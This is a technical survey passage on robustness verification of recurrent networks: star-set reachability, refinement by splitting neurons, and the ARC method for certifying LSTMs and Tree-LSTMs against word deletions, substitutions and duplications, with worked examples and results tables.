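$$\Theta = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i} \alpha_i v_i \;:\; C\alpha \le d,\;\; l \le \alpha \le u \,\Big\}$$

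A star has a centre $c$, directions $v_i$, and variables $\alpha_i$ that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. If the only inequalities are $-1 \le \alpha_i \le 1$, the star is a zonotope. Adding inequalities $C\alpha \le d$ lets a verifier cut the set along a plane and describe both pieces exactly.

One update of the set of hidden states is

$$H_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((W H_{t-1} + b) \oplus V X_t\big)$$

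The symbol $\oplus$ stands for the Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of one element from each set. To add two stars, the verifier adds their centres, joins their lists of directions and keeps both lists of inequalities. The sum introduces no error because the change to the new item does not depend on the changes to earlier ones.

The verifier then applies the ReLU one coordinate at a time. If a coordinate can be either positive or negative, the verifier cuts the star at zero. It leaves the positive piece unchanged and sets the coordinate to zero throughout the negative piece. The result is exact, but each cut turns one star into two. With $n$ hidden units and $p$ output units, there can be up to $2^{Tn+p}$ stars after $T$ steps. The number of inequalities in each star grows only linearly with $T$.

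The toy neuron, with inputs between −3 and 3, reaches this worst case. Every star contains the state 0, so adding the next input always produces both positive and negative values, and every star splits. After 20 steps there are 1,048,576 stars, although together they cover only the interval $[0,60]$. The separate stars record which inputs lead to which states. If a star overlaps the forbidden outputs, its variables and inequalities describe all the input sequences in that star that violate the property. The exact method is therefore sound and complete, and it produces counterexamples.

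Stars split less often in real networks. Tran and colleagues tested a small speaker-recognition network on 25 inputs, repeating each input at every time step and allowing each number to change by up to 0.01. At 20 steps, ten of the inputs still needed only one star. The most difficult input needed 3 stars at five steps, 34 at ten, 377 at fifteen and 4,181 at twenty, an increase of about 1.6-fold per step. The time for that input rose from 0.05 to 378 seconds. On average, the exact method was still about ten times as fast as RNSVerify at 20 steps.

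#### One star instead of many

To stop the splitting, the verifier can replace the two pieces by a triangle that contains both. If the input $x$ of a ReLU ranges from $l<0$ to $u>0$, a new variable $\alpha_{\text{new}}$ stands for its output, with the constraints

$$\alpha_{\text{new}} \ge 0,\qquad \alpha_{\text{new}} \ge x,\qquad \alpha_{\text{new}} \le \frac{u\,(x-l)}{u-l}$$

The set remains a single star, and the method is still sound but no longer complete. Most of the computation now goes into finding $l$ and $u$, which takes two linear programs per neuron. A cruder estimate uses only the limits on the variables and needs no linear program. A setting called the relaxation factor determines how many neurons get the crude estimate, and the verifier solves linear programs only for the neurons with the largest triangles. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent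 Neural Networks* also ranks ReLUs by triangle area to choose which ones to relax.

Tran and colleagues compared both extremes with RnnVerify, Jacoby and colleagues' invariant-based tool, on six speaker-recognition networks. The table shows how many of the 25 inputs each method proved robust at 20 steps and the average time per input.

| Memory units in the two recurrent layers | RnnVerify | Triangles, ranges from linear programs | Triangles, estimated ranges |
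|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 25 (4.98 s) | 23 (0.08 s) | 23 (0.05 s) |
| 2 and 2 | 25 (8.31 s) | 9 (91.68 s) | 6 (0.28 s) |
| 4 and 0 | 12 (150.75 s) | 25 (0.13 s) | 24 (0.05 s) |
| 4 and 2 | 15 (14.07 s) | 18 (14.28 s) | 15 (0.33 s) |
| 4 and 4 | 8 (2.61 s) | 21 (509.02 s) | 12 (0.43 s) |
| 8 and 0 | 2 (14.37 s) | 17 (10.60 s) | 9 (0.07 s) |

The largest speed-up, about 5,000-fold, was on the network with four units in one layer, using estimated ranges. On the network with four units in each layer, the version with linear programs proved far more than RnnVerify but took almost 200 times as long.

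Across all lengths from 2 to 20 steps, Tran and colleagues proved 2,463 of 2,850 queries using triangles with linear programs and 1,978 using triangles with estimates. For RnnVerify, the text of their paper gives a total of 2,191, but its counts for the individual networks add up to 1,918. Jacoby and colleagues proved almost the same number, 1,919, in their own experiment. The advantage of the triangles over RnnVerify is therefore probably larger than the 12.5% that Tran and colleagues report.

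Tran and colleagues also doubt some of RnnVerify's proofs. Jacoby and colleagues had reported the small network robust on all 25 inputs, at every length up to 20. The exact star method found counterexamples for 12 of them at 20 steps. RnnVerify still classified all 25 as robust when Tran and colleagues allowed input changes of 1 instead of 0.01. The disagreement could come from an error in either tool or from a difference in how they interpret the network, but counterexamples are strong evidence because anyone can check them by running the network.

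All of these networks use ReLU. For LSTMs and GRUs, *StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, combines stars with enclosures of the gate products. It also removes older variables, which saves memory but loosens the bounds. Its LSTM experiment covers only two time steps, so it doesn't show how well stars work on long sequences in gated networks.

### Splitting only a few neurons

A verifier can split only the few neurons that matter most, rather than all or none. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) start from POPQORN's linear bounds and split neurons only when the proof fails. They look for neurons whose input range crosses zero, where straight lines fit the activation function worst. The verifier splits the range of one such neuron at one time step into two cases, $[l,0]$ and $[0,u]$, and recomputes the bounds for all later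 steps in each case. Every permitted input belongs to at least one case, so the property holds if both proofs succeed. If one fails, the verifier splits another neuron.

Lin and Hong illustrate this with invented numbers. The lower bound on the correct class is 0.18 and the highest upper bound on another class is 0.21, so the proof fails. Splitting one neuron at the first time step produces two cases that both pass, with bounds of 0.23 against 0.19 in one and 0.27 against 0.17 in the other.

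Splitting a ReLU at zero makes it linear on each side, so its bounds are exact. Sigmoid and tanh are still curved on both sides, and zero may not be the best place to split them. For LSTMs, the method therefore splits at the point that minimizes the total area between the bounding lines.

With $n$ neurons and $T$ steps, there may be $nT$ candidates for splitting, and each further level of splitting can double the number of cases. Lin and Hong choose among the candidates using SHAP, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to a given output. They score each neuron at each time step and keep the five highest-scoring candidates whose ranges cross zero. The verifier handles these in time order because a tighter bound at an early step also tightens the bounds at later steps. The ranking affects which properties the verifier can prove, but not whether its proofs are sound.

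In the experiments, the permitted change increased in steps of 0.001 until the unrefined proof failed, and the proof was then retried with refinement at that size. The table shows the results for plain recurrent networks with 64 hidden units. In every row, the unrefined proof eventually failed on all 50 samples, and the last two columns show how many of these were then proved with refinement.

| Data | Time steps | ReLU | tanh |
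|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, read in slices | 8 | 32 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 images, read in slices | 12 | 26 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 images, read in slices | 24 | 12 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 images, read in slices | 32 | 12 | 4 |
| Pen strokes of handwritten digits | 30 | 10 | 9 |
| Pen strokes of handwritten digits | 35 | 6 | 4 |
| Pen strokes of handwritten digits | 40 | 7 | 2 |
| Pen strokes of handwritten digits | 45 | 3 | 6 |

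Recovery mostly declines as sequences get longer, because a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of an error that builds up over more steps. A recovered sample may also be a small gain, because the unrefined proof had already succeeded for a change only 0.001 smaller, unless it failed at the first size tried.

Refinement recovered 38 of 49 failed samples at two time steps and 15 of 50 at seven, on LSTMs with 8 hidden units that read handwritten digits. Each LSTM step adds several gate approximations, so a single split fixes a smaller share of them in a longer sequence.

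Refinement took longer than the unrefined method at every length tested. Tanh networks consistently took longer to verify than ReLU networks, because the verifier must fit new lines to the tanh curve in every case, while a split ReLU needs no approximation. The time to compute the SHAP scores was about the same for both and grew steadily with sequence length. Checking the cases took most of the running time.

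### One length at a time

An unrolled network accepts sequences of only one length. A star-set analysis can continue from step $T$ to step $T+1$ without restarting, but each new item in the sequence adds variables, and the proof covers only the steps computed so far.

An input can switch between robust and not robust as the sequence gets longer. In the exact star analysis, one of the 25 inputs was robust at 5 steps, not robust at 10, robust at 15 and not robust at 20. A proof that covers sequences of any length needs an inductive invariant, but the toy neuron's intervals $[0,3t]$ keep growing and never become one.

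The number and order of the items also stay fixed. Deleting a word from a sentence moves all the later words forward by one step, and the resulting sequence lies outside the set the verifier analysed. The verifier would need another run to cover that sequence, and one more for every other combination of deletions and duplications.

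## Certifying many edited versions of a sentence at once

Substitutions are easier to verify than deletions or duplications because they leave the length of the sentence unchanged. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) put a box around the vectors of each word and its synonyms and pass these boxes through the LSTM once. The result covers every combination of substitutions, a median of $10^{31}$ per film review in the IMDB dataset. But the method cannot handle deletions or limit the number of substitutions, for example to two per sentence.

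Zhang and colleagues compute their per-input certificates with ARC (Abstract Recursive Certification), which removes both restrictions. ARC keeps a separate box of hidden states for each number of edits made so far, and all edited sentences that begin the same way share these boxes.

### Describing the permitted edits

ARC's language for describing edits comes from an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020). A transformation $T$ is a pair $(\varphi, f)$. The match function $\varphi$ takes $s$ consecutive words and returns 1 if the transformation applies to them and 0 otherwise. The replace function $f$ takes the matched words and returns a set of possible replacements, each $t$ words long. Both $s$ and $t$ are fixed for each transformation.

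| Edit | Words matched ($s$) | Words put in their place ($t$) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a stop word | 1 | 0 |
| Replace a word with a synonym | 1 | 1 |
| Duplicate a word | 1 | 2 |
| Swap two neighbouring words | 2 | 2 |
| Shorten "one of the most" to "the most" | 4 | 2 |

A perturbation space is a list of transformations with budgets:

$$S = \{(T_1,\delta_1),\dots,(T_n,\delta_n)\}$$

The budget $\delta_k$ is the maximum number of times $T_k$ may apply. Every match must lie in the original sentence, no two matches may overlap, and all replacements happen in parallel, so one edit cannot act on the result of another. With a budget of two duplications, "very good" can become "very very good good" but not "very very very good", because that would match the original "very" twice.

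### Grouping the hidden states

The sentences "to the movie" and "to the film" share their first two words, so the LSTM reaches the same state after "to the" in both. Memoisation stores this state and reuses it. The difficulty is finding which edited sentences share a beginning without listing them all.

ARC groups the LSTM's states by the edits used, the length of the edited text and the part of the original sentence it covers. Let $e = (e_1,\dots,e_n)$, where $e_k$ is the number of times transformation $T_k$ has been applied so far. The set $H^{e}_{i,j}$ contains every state the LSTM can be in after reading $i$ words that were produced by editing the first $j$ words of the original, using each $T_k$ exactly $e_k$ times. The starting set is $H^{0}_{0,0} = \{h_0\}$.

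Since edits cannot overlap, an edited version of the first $j$ words can end in only two ways.

In one case, the edits leave the last original word $x_j$ untouched. The text before it is then an edited version of the first $j-1$ words, with length $i-1$ and the same edit counts. Updating every state in $H^{e}_{i-1,j-1}$ once with $x_j$ gives the new states.

In the other case, some transformation $T_k$ has just replaced the last $s_k$ original words with $t_k$ new ones. The text before the replacement covers $j-s_k$ original words, has length $i-t_k$, and uses $T_k$ one fewer time. The LSTM reads each possible replacement, starting from each state in the set for that earlier text.

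Together, the two cases give the recurrence

$$H^{e}_{i,j} = \{F(x_j,h) : h\in H^{e}_{i-1,j-1}\}\;\cup\;\bigcup_{k}\,\{F(z,h) : z\in f_k(x_{j-s_k+1}\dots x_j),\; h\in H^{e-\mathbf 1_k}_{i-t_k,\,j-s_k}\}$$

where $k$ runs over the transformations that match the words ending at $x_j$ and have $e_k > 0$. The symbol $\mathbf 1_k$ stands for one use of $T_k$. $F(z,h)$ means that the LSTM reads the words of $z$ one after another, starting from state $h$. If $z$ is empty, as in a deletion, the state remains $h$.

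Both cases refer only to shorter prefixes of the original sentence, so ARC can fill in the sets from left to right. At the end of a sentence of length $L$, it collects the sets $H^{e}_{i,L}$ for all edit counts within the budgets. Each $e_k$ ranges from 0 to $\delta_k$, so there are $\prod_k(\delta_k+1)$ combinations.

### "To the movie"

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with the sentence "to the movie". The budgets allow at most one deletion, of "to" or "the", and at most one substitution, of "film" or "movies" for "movie". There are three choices for the deletion, including none, and three for the last word, so the perturbation space contains nine strings.

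Here $e$ is the pair (deletions, substitutions). The set $H^{(0,0)}_{2,2}$ covers the first two original words with no edits, so it contains only the state after "to the". The set $H^{(1,0)}_{1,2}$ covers the same two words with one deletion, so it contains two states. If "to" was deleted, the LSTM reads "the" from its starting state. If "the" was deleted, the LSTM stays in the state it reached after "to".

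The last word then leads to four groups of final states:

| Deletions | Substitutions | Set | Strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $H^{(0,0)}_{3,3}$ | to the movie |
| 1 | 0 | $H^{(1,0)}_{2,3}$ | the movie; to movie |
| 0 | 1 | $H^{(0,1)}_{3,3}$ | to the film; to the movies |
| 1 | 1 | $H^{(1,1)}_{2,3}$ | the film; the movies; to film; to movies |

Processing the nine strings separately takes 21 LSTM updates. The recurrence takes 12, one for each distinct beginning.

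Memoisation alone does not solve the problem, because each string still has its own final state. A 20-word sentence with two synonyms per word and up to five substitutions allowed has 583,569 versions, and the final sets would contain a state for each.

### From sets to boxes

To stop this growth, ARC replaces every set of states with a single box. It also puts a box around the possible replacement words. If one coordinate of the word vector is 0.1 for "movie" and 0.15 for "film", the box has the interval $[0.1, 0.15]$ in that coordinate. ARC updates the boxes using interval arithmetic on the gates, and replaces each union with a join, the smallest box that contains both boxes:

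$$\hat H^{e}_{i,j} = \hat F\big(\alpha(\{x_j\}),\hat H^{e}_{i-1,j-1}\big)\;\sqcup\;\bigsqcup_{k}\hat F\big(\alpha(f_k(x_{j-s_k+1}\dots x_j)),\hat H^{e-\mathbf 1_k}_{i-t_k,\,j-s_k}\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ gives the smallest box around a set, $\sqcup$ is the join and $\hat F$ is the LSTM update on boxes. "To the movie" now takes seven box updates.

Joining two boxes usually adds states that neither contains. For example, joining $[1,2]$ and $[10,12]$, whose lengths total 3, gives $[1,12]$, which has length 11. With several coordinates, a join also adds new combinations of values.

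A small invented network shows how this can defeat a proof. It has two of the toy neurons side by side, so its state is a pair of numbers. The word vectors are $(2,0)$ for "to", $(0,2)$ for "the", $(1,1)$ for "movie", $(1,2)$ for "film" and $(2,1)$ for "movies". None of these numbers is negative, so the ReLU changes nothing and the final state is the sum of the word vectors. The two coordinates of the final state must add up to more than 3.

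| Edits | Final states | Box | Smallest true sum | Smallest sum in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3,3) | the point (3,3) | 6 | 6 |
| One deletion | (1,3), (3,1) | $[1,3]\times[1,3]$ | 4 | 2 |
| One substitution | (3,4), (4,3) | $[3,4]\times[3,4]$ | 7 | 6 |
| Both | (1,4), (2,3), (3,2), (4,1) | $[1,4]\times[1,4]$ | 5 | 2 |

All nine strings meet the requirement, but ARC cannot prove it. The problem begins after the first two words, when ARC joins the state after "to", $(2,0)$, with the state after "the", $(0,2)$. The resulting box $[0,2]\times[0,2]$ contains $(0,0)$, the state after deleting both words, although the budget allows only one deletion.

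Replacing several words at once can cause a similar problem. If "good film" may become "great movie" or "fine picture", the boxes for the two positions also cover "great picture" and "fine movie". Zhang and colleagues avoid this in their rules for film reviews, perhaps by accident. For example, their interchangeable phrases include every combination of "the", "this" or "a" with "movie" or "film".

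The boxes are useful only if the possible replacements have similar vectors. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) points out that allowing any word or character to replace any other gives a box that contains every sentence of the same length. The paper also argues that interval methods need inputs of fixed length. ARC avoids this restriction because its boxes contain hidden states, which have the same number of coordinates however many words the LSTM has read.

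### Why the result is sound

Zhang and colleagues first prove, by induction on the edit counts and the two lengths, that the recurrence without boxes produces exactly the right states. If the smaller sets are correct, the two cases add every possible ending of the edited text and nothing else.

We can show by induction that each box contains the set it replaces. The first box contains $h_0$. The box around a group of words contains all their vectors. Interval arithmetic takes a box of word vectors and a box of previous states and gives a box that contains every new state they can produce. A join contains both of the boxes it combines. The join of the final boxes therefore contains the final state of every string in the perturbation space.

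ARC then computes an upper bound, over the final box, on a loss that is negative when the prediction is correct and zero or positive when it is wrong. If the bound is negative, every edited sentence gets the correct label, and ARC issues a certificate. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

### The number of updates

At first sight, the number of boxes seems to grow with the square of the sentence length, because $i$ and $j$ can each take many values. But most of the sets are empty. Each use of $T_k$ changes the length by $t_k - s_k$, so a set can be non-empty only if

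$$i = j + \sum_k e_k\,(t_k - s_k)$$

Together, $j$ and the edit counts determine $i$. For instance, deleting one of the three words in "to the movie" leaves a length of 2.

For a sentence of length $L$, ARC therefore needs at most about $L\cdot\prod_k(\delta_k+1)$ boxes. To compute each one, it considers the untouched word and up to $n$ transformations, whose replacements are usually only a word or two long. Zhang and colleagues give the total number of LSTM updates as

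$$O\Big(L\cdot n\cdot\prod_{k=1}^{n}\delta_k\Big)$$

Interval arithmetic computes a lower and an upper bound, so each box update costs about as much as two ordinary updates.

The formula is linear in sentence length, but it understates the effect of adding transformations. If each of $n$ transformations has a budget of one, the product of the budgets is 1, but there are $2^n$ combinations of edit counts. The film-review rules have four transformations with a budget of one and a fifth with a budget of two, so the product is 2, but ARC has to consider 48 combinations. The formula is therefore valid only if the number of transformations is fixed, as it is for any given perturbation space.

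The savings are still very large. For a 20-word sentence in which every word has two synonyms, the numbers are:

| Substitutions allowed | Versions of the sentence | Box updates in ARC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 59 |
| 2 | 801 | 96 |
| 3 | 9,921 | 131 |
| 4 | 87,441 | 164 |
| 5 | 583,569 | 195 |

Processing all the versions for a budget of five separately would take about 11.7 million ordinary updates.

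The same method works on characters. Zhang and colleagues (2020) counted 20,252,321,116 versions of a 300-character text with up to four characters deleted and one replaced by one from a neighbouring key. The recurrence covers them all with at most 15 box updates per character, or 4,500 in total.

Having few updates does not guarantee useful bounds, because the wrapping effect can still enlarge the boxes after the last edit. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) construct an LSTM with two hidden units in which the effect of small input changes stays small, but the output box settles at a width of at least 0.94 however small the changes are. In the gated networks they trained, the boxes reached their maximum width after a few dozen items, while zonotopes remained useful for longer. Zhang and colleagues note that ARC could use zonotopes too, but joining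 them is harder because there is generally no single smallest zonotope containing both.

### One sentence and a finite set of edits

Every string in the perturbation space has a limited length. The longest possible one uses all the edits that add words and none that remove them, so its length is at most

$$L + \sum_k \delta_k\,\max(t_k - s_k,\,0)$$

Because of this limit, ARC provides per-input certificates but no long-horizon or all-time proofs.

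The user also has to list the edits in advance. Other methods need no such list. *AdaptDel* (2025), for example, certifies that a prediction stays the same under any combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions within a chosen edit distance. It uses randomised smoothing, which takes a classifier's most common prediction over many copies of the text with random deletions. Such certificates are statistical, whereas ARC's hold with certainty.

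Abad Rocamora and colleagues obtain certificates without random sampling, but for convolutional networks instead of LSTMs. They compute the largest change that a single character edit can make to the difference between two class scores. Dividing the actual difference by this number and rounding down gives the number of edits that cannot change the prediction. Their certificates cover one or two character edits on standard datasets, but the edits can be of any kind.

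### Reading in both directions

A bidirectional LSTM (Bi-LSTM) consists of one LSTM that reads left to right and another that reads right to left. The classifier uses the final states of both.

ARC runs once in each direction. For the backward run, it reverses the sentence and adapts the transformations. If $x^R$ is the reverse of $x$, the new functions are

$$\varphi^R(x) = \varphi(x^R),\qquad f^R(x) = \{z^R : z\in f(x^R)\}$$

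For example, the rule that shortens "one of the most" to "the most" now matches "most the of one" and replaces it with "most the".

This doubles the work and loses some information. The two final boxes do not record which edits produced which states. The classifier's bounds must therefore allow for a forward state from "the movie" paired with a backward state from "to movie", although no single sentence produces both.

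### Attention and half-finished edits

Some LSTM classifiers compute their answer from an attention-weighted average of the states at all positions, so a verifier needs a box for every position, not just the last one.

Joining all the boxes $\hat H^{e}_{i,j}$ for a given position $i$ would make the method unsound, as Zhang and colleagues show with a transformation that swaps two neighbouring words. The text "to the" can become "the to", so the first state can be the one after "to" or the one after "the". But the only non-empty set for $i=1$ contains just the state after "to", because the recurrence processes the swap as a single replacement of two words and never stores the state between them.

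ARC therefore uses a second family of sets for networks with attention. These sets also contain the states after the first word of a replacement, after the first two words, and so on. This multiplies the number of updates by at most the length of the longest replacement.

As printed, the recurrence for these sets also continues from half-finished replacements as if they were complete. If the sentence is "to the movie" and the budget allows one swap, the recurrence includes the state after "the movie", although no permitted version begins with those words. These extra states can loosen the bounds, but the method remains sound because no state is missing.

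### Other ways to respect a budget

Before ARC, interval methods had difficulty accounting for a limit on the number of edits. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tried to include the limit in the box. For a limit of $\delta$ edits, they took each version of the sentence with one edit, moved its vectors $\delta$ times as far from the original, and enclosed all the results. If "movie" has the value 0.1 and its replacement "film" has 0.15, a limit of two edits extends the range to 0.2, beyond the value of either word.

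This works only for edits that preserve length and for networks whose first layer is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant). It was not available for recurrent networks, which the 2020 paper names as a limitation. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, add that if the first layer processes each position separately, this stretching gives looser bounds than allowing every word to change.

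For substitutions, Xu and colleagues use a different approach. They first compute a linear lower bound on the network's output, as POPQORN does. If $v(w)$ is the vector of word $w$, the bound has the form

$$b + \sum_{j=1}^{L} W_j\,v(\hat w_j)$$

where $\hat w_j$ is the word at position $j$ after any substitution. They then look for the substitutions that make this expression smallest. Let $g_{m,j}$ be its smallest value over the first $j$ words with $m$ substitutions. For $m$ and $j$ above zero,

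$$g_{m,j} = \min\Big(g_{m,j-1} + W_j\,v(w_j),\;\; g_{m-1,j-1} + \min_{w'} W_j\,v(w')\Big)$$

where $w'$ runs over the permitted substitutes for $w_j$. The final bound is the smallest $g_{m,L}$ for $m$ from 0 to $\delta$.

The two terms correspond to ARC's two cases, an untouched word and a word that has just been replaced. Zhang and colleagues therefore call this method a special case of ARC whose perturbation space contains only substitutions. Since substitutions preserve length, $i$ always equals $j$. The two methods share the structure of the recurrence, but ARC stores boxes of hidden states, while $g_{m,j}$ is a single number computed after bounding the whole network.

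The linear form also makes the problem easier than it looks from the recurrence. Each substitution changes only its own term in the sum, so the worst case consists of the $\delta$ substitutions that lower the sum most. If three possible substitutions lower it by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the worst case with a budget of two lowers it by 0.8. This shortcut does not work for ARC, because the effect of replacing a word depends on the LSTM's state when it reads that word.

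In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, plain interval bounds did not account for the budget, so one LSTM had the same verified accuracy, 78.2%, for every budget from one to six substitutions. The most efficient version of their method also uses these bounds inside the network and accounts for the budget only in the last step. ARC also uses intervals, but it counts the edits at every word, so the budget limits the intervals throughout the sentence.

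## Extending the method to trees

For sequences, ARC reuses computation between edited sentences that share a prefix. In a Tree-LSTM, the state at a node depends only on the words below that node. Zhang and colleagues therefore extend ARC to trees by storing boxes for subtrees instead of prefixes.

Trees also limit how far an edit spreads. Replacing the first word of a 16-word sentence changes all 16 states of an LSTM, but in a balanced tree it changes only the leaf and its four ancestors. The drawback is that there may be edits below both inputs of a merge.

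### Dividing the edits between two children

Let $H^e_v$ be the set of states the Tree-LSTM can reach at node $v$ when the edits below $v$ use each transformation $T_k$ exactly $e_k$ times. The two length indices from the sequence version are no longer needed, because the node identifies the part of the sentence. With no edits, a leaf $u$ with the word $x_u$ has a single reachable state, so $H^0_u = \{F(x_u, h_0)\}$.

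An internal node $v$ has two children, $v_1$ and $v_2$. If the edits below the left child use up the counts $a$, the right child must account for the remaining $e-a$. ARC considers every possible division:

$$H^{e}_{v} = \bigcup_{0\le a\le e}\{G(h,g) : h\in H^{a}_{v_1},\; g\in H^{e-a}_{v_2}\}$$

Here $G$ is the Tree-LSTM's merge, and $a$ runs over all vectors of counts between 0 and $e$. Edits to the left subtree do not restrict edits to the right subtree, so every pair of states in the union comes from a permitted tree. As with sequences, ARC then replaces each set with a box and each union with a join.

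Suppose a node has to account for two deletions and one substitution. The deletions can divide in three ways and the substitution in two, so ARC evaluates the merge six times and joins the results. In general, $e_k$ uses of $T_k$ divide in $e_k+1$ ways. Adding this up over all counts from 0 to the budget $\delta_k$ gives $1+2+\dots+(\delta_k+1)$, so the number of evaluations per node is at most

$$\prod_k \frac{(\delta_k+1)(\delta_k+2)}{2}$$

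With two transformations and a budget of two each, a node stores $3\times3=9$ boxes and needs $6\times6=36$ evaluations. The table compares these counts with the sequence version when the edits are deletion and substitution. A binary tree has one fewer internal node than words, so the last two columns are roughly comparable.

| Budget for each edit | Boxes per word or node | LSTM updates per word | Merges per internal node |
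|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 15 | 36 |
| 3 | 16 | 28 | 100 |
| 5 | 36 | 66 | 441 |

Zhang and colleagues give the total cost as $O\big(|t|\cdot(\prod_k\delta_k)^2\big)$ for a tree $t$ of size $|t|$. This is linear in the tree's size and quadratic in the product of the budgets, whereas the cost for sequences is linear in both. As before, the formula holds only for a fixed number of transformations, because with $n$ transformations that each have a budget of one, a node may need $3^n$ merges.

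These counts are upper limits. Edits cannot overlap, so a leaf can have at most one, and most boxes near the bottom of the tree are empty. If every right child is a leaf, the tree is equivalent to a sequence. Each right child then has only two non-empty boxes, one for the original word and one for its synonyms, and a budget of two requires 15 merges per node, the same as the number of updates the LSTM needs per word. The number of merges is quadratic only where both children contain several words.

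### Three edits on a small tree

The parse tree for the earlier phrase "to the movie" first joins "the" and "movie" and then adds "to". If $s(w)$ is the leaf state for the word $w$, the state at the root is $G(s(\text{to}), G(s(\text{the}), s(\text{movie})))$. Each edit changes the root state as follows.

| Edit | Change to the tree | State at the root |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "movie" with "film" | The leaf gets a new word | $G(s(\text{to}), G(s(\text{the}), s(\text{film})))$ |
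| Duplicate "to" | The leaf becomes a node with two identical leaves | $G(G(s(\text{to}), s(\text{to})), G(s(\text{the}), s(\text{movie})))$ |
| Delete "the" | "movie" takes the place of its parent | $G(s(\text{to}), s(\text{movie}))$ |

ARC handles substitution and duplication at the leaf. For a substitution, the leaf's box encloses the states of all permitted synonyms. For a duplication, the box contains only $G(h,h)$, where $h$ is the leaf's original state.

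Deletion is more awkward because a deleted leaf has no state to pass upwards. The parent has to skip the merge and take the state of the remaining child. With a larger budget, a whole subtree can disappear. Suppose the tree for "tired of it" first joins "of" and "it", and both count as stop words. Deleting one leaves the other in their parent's place, while deleting both removes the subtree, so "tired" moves up to the root.

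Zhang and colleagues call a subtree deletable if it contains only stop words and no more of them than the number of deletions to be made. If the left child $v_1$ is deletable and contains $|v_1|$ words, ARC adds the set

$$H^{\,e-|v_1|\mathbf 1_{\text{del}}}_{v_2}$$

to $H^e_v$, where $\mathbf 1_{\text{del}}$ stands for one deletion. It does the same with the children exchanged if $v_2$ is deletable. For "tired of it" with exactly two deletions, the merge equation alone produces nothing, and the added set supplies the one correct state, $s(\text{tired})$. Without that set, the method would be unsound.

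These extra sets need no new merges. Computing the nine permitted versions of "to the movie" separately takes 12 merges, and ARC needs six.

### Results on film reviews

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains about 11,800 sentences from film reviews, with parse trees and labels from five sentiment classes. The task is difficult even without edits. Zhu and colleagues classified 48.0% of whole sentences correctly with their version of the tree node, compared with 41.0% for a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical baseline.

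The table gives percentages of the test set, with each edit used up to twice. Normal training gave 50.3% accuracy on unedited sentences. "ARC training" means training that includes ARC's bound in the loss.

| Permitted edits | Normal: certified | Normal: exhaustive | ARC training: accuracy | ARC training: certified | ARC training: exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion and substitution | 4.1 | 33.8 | 46.4 | 30.9 | 41.9 |
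| Duplication and substitution | 0.0 | 17.9 | 46.1 | 17.1 | 37.6 |
| Deletion and duplication | 0.0 | 25.7 | 46.5 | 19.2 | 40.0 |

ARC training lowered accuracy by about four points and raised exhaustive accuracy by 14 points on average. Training on randomly edited or adversarial examples also made the networks more robust, but ARC could certify at most 1.6% of the test set for any of these networks.

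The certified figures are weak in absolute terms. A network that gave every sentence the same answer would be perfectly robust, and if that answer were the most common of the five classes, it would be correct on at least 20% of the test set. That could beat the certified accuracy in both rows that include duplication. The trained networks do much better than this under exhaustive checking, so the certified figures are low mostly because the method fails to prove robustness that the networks have.

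### Why the gap is wider than for sequences

For LSTMs trained with ARC on the same three combinations of edits, certified accuracy was 94%, 87% and 93% of exhaustive accuracy, compared with 74%, 45% and 48% for Tree-LSTMs. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the explanations here are conjecture.

The larger number of classes may partly explain why fewer proofs succeed on trees. The LSTMs had to separate only two classes, positive and negative. With five classes, the correct class's score must stay above four others, and neighbouring classes such as "positive" and "very positive" probably have similar scores. A box of the same width would then cause more proofs to fail.

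Zhang and colleagues also gave the certified part of the loss less weight when training the Tree-LSTMs. They tried maximum weights between 0.5 and 1.0 for the LSTMs but only 0.05 to 0.10 for the Tree-LSTMs, so training penalized wide boxes much less in the Tree-LSTMs. Perhaps larger weights stopped the Tree-LSTMs from learning the task.

The structure of the node probably also contributes. *STR-Cert* (2024), a study of certified text recognition in images, attributes the poor results of its LSTM-based models to the products inside each cell. A binary Tree-LSTM node has four such products, one more than an LSTM cell, because each child has its own forget gate. The states of both children can also be wide boxes, while an LSTM reads most words as exact vectors.

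Depth is a less convincing explanation. A word in a reasonably balanced tree passes through fewer updates than the first word of a sequence, and long paths do not always prevent certification. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* includes a toy task in which an LSTM must detect whether the first and last words of a sequence match, while an attacker may replace every word in between. After certified training, the LSTM's predictions on all 1,000 test sequences were correct and certified, although no training sequence was longer than ten words.

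Duplication seems particularly harmful in trees, since both combinations that include it have the widest gaps. Any word can be duplicated but only stop words can be deleted, so duplication makes ARC join states from more versions of the tree. Training both kinds of network on the same two-class labels, with the same weight on the certified loss, would separate some of these causes, but Zhang and colleagues report no such experiment.

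### What the certificate assumes about the parser

ARC starts from the parse tree of the original sentence and edits that tree by fixed rules. In a deployed system, a parser would parse the edited sentence from scratch and might produce a different tree. For example, when "to" is deleted from "nothing to like", ARC moves "like" up one level in the tree, but a parser given "nothing like" may treat "like" as a preposition instead of a verb.

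The certificate therefore covers the network on the trees that the rules produce, but not the parser and network together. The exhaustive accuracy has the same limitation because it uses the same edited trees. A guarantee for the whole system would need either a proof that the parser returns these trees or a perturbation space that includes every tree it might return.

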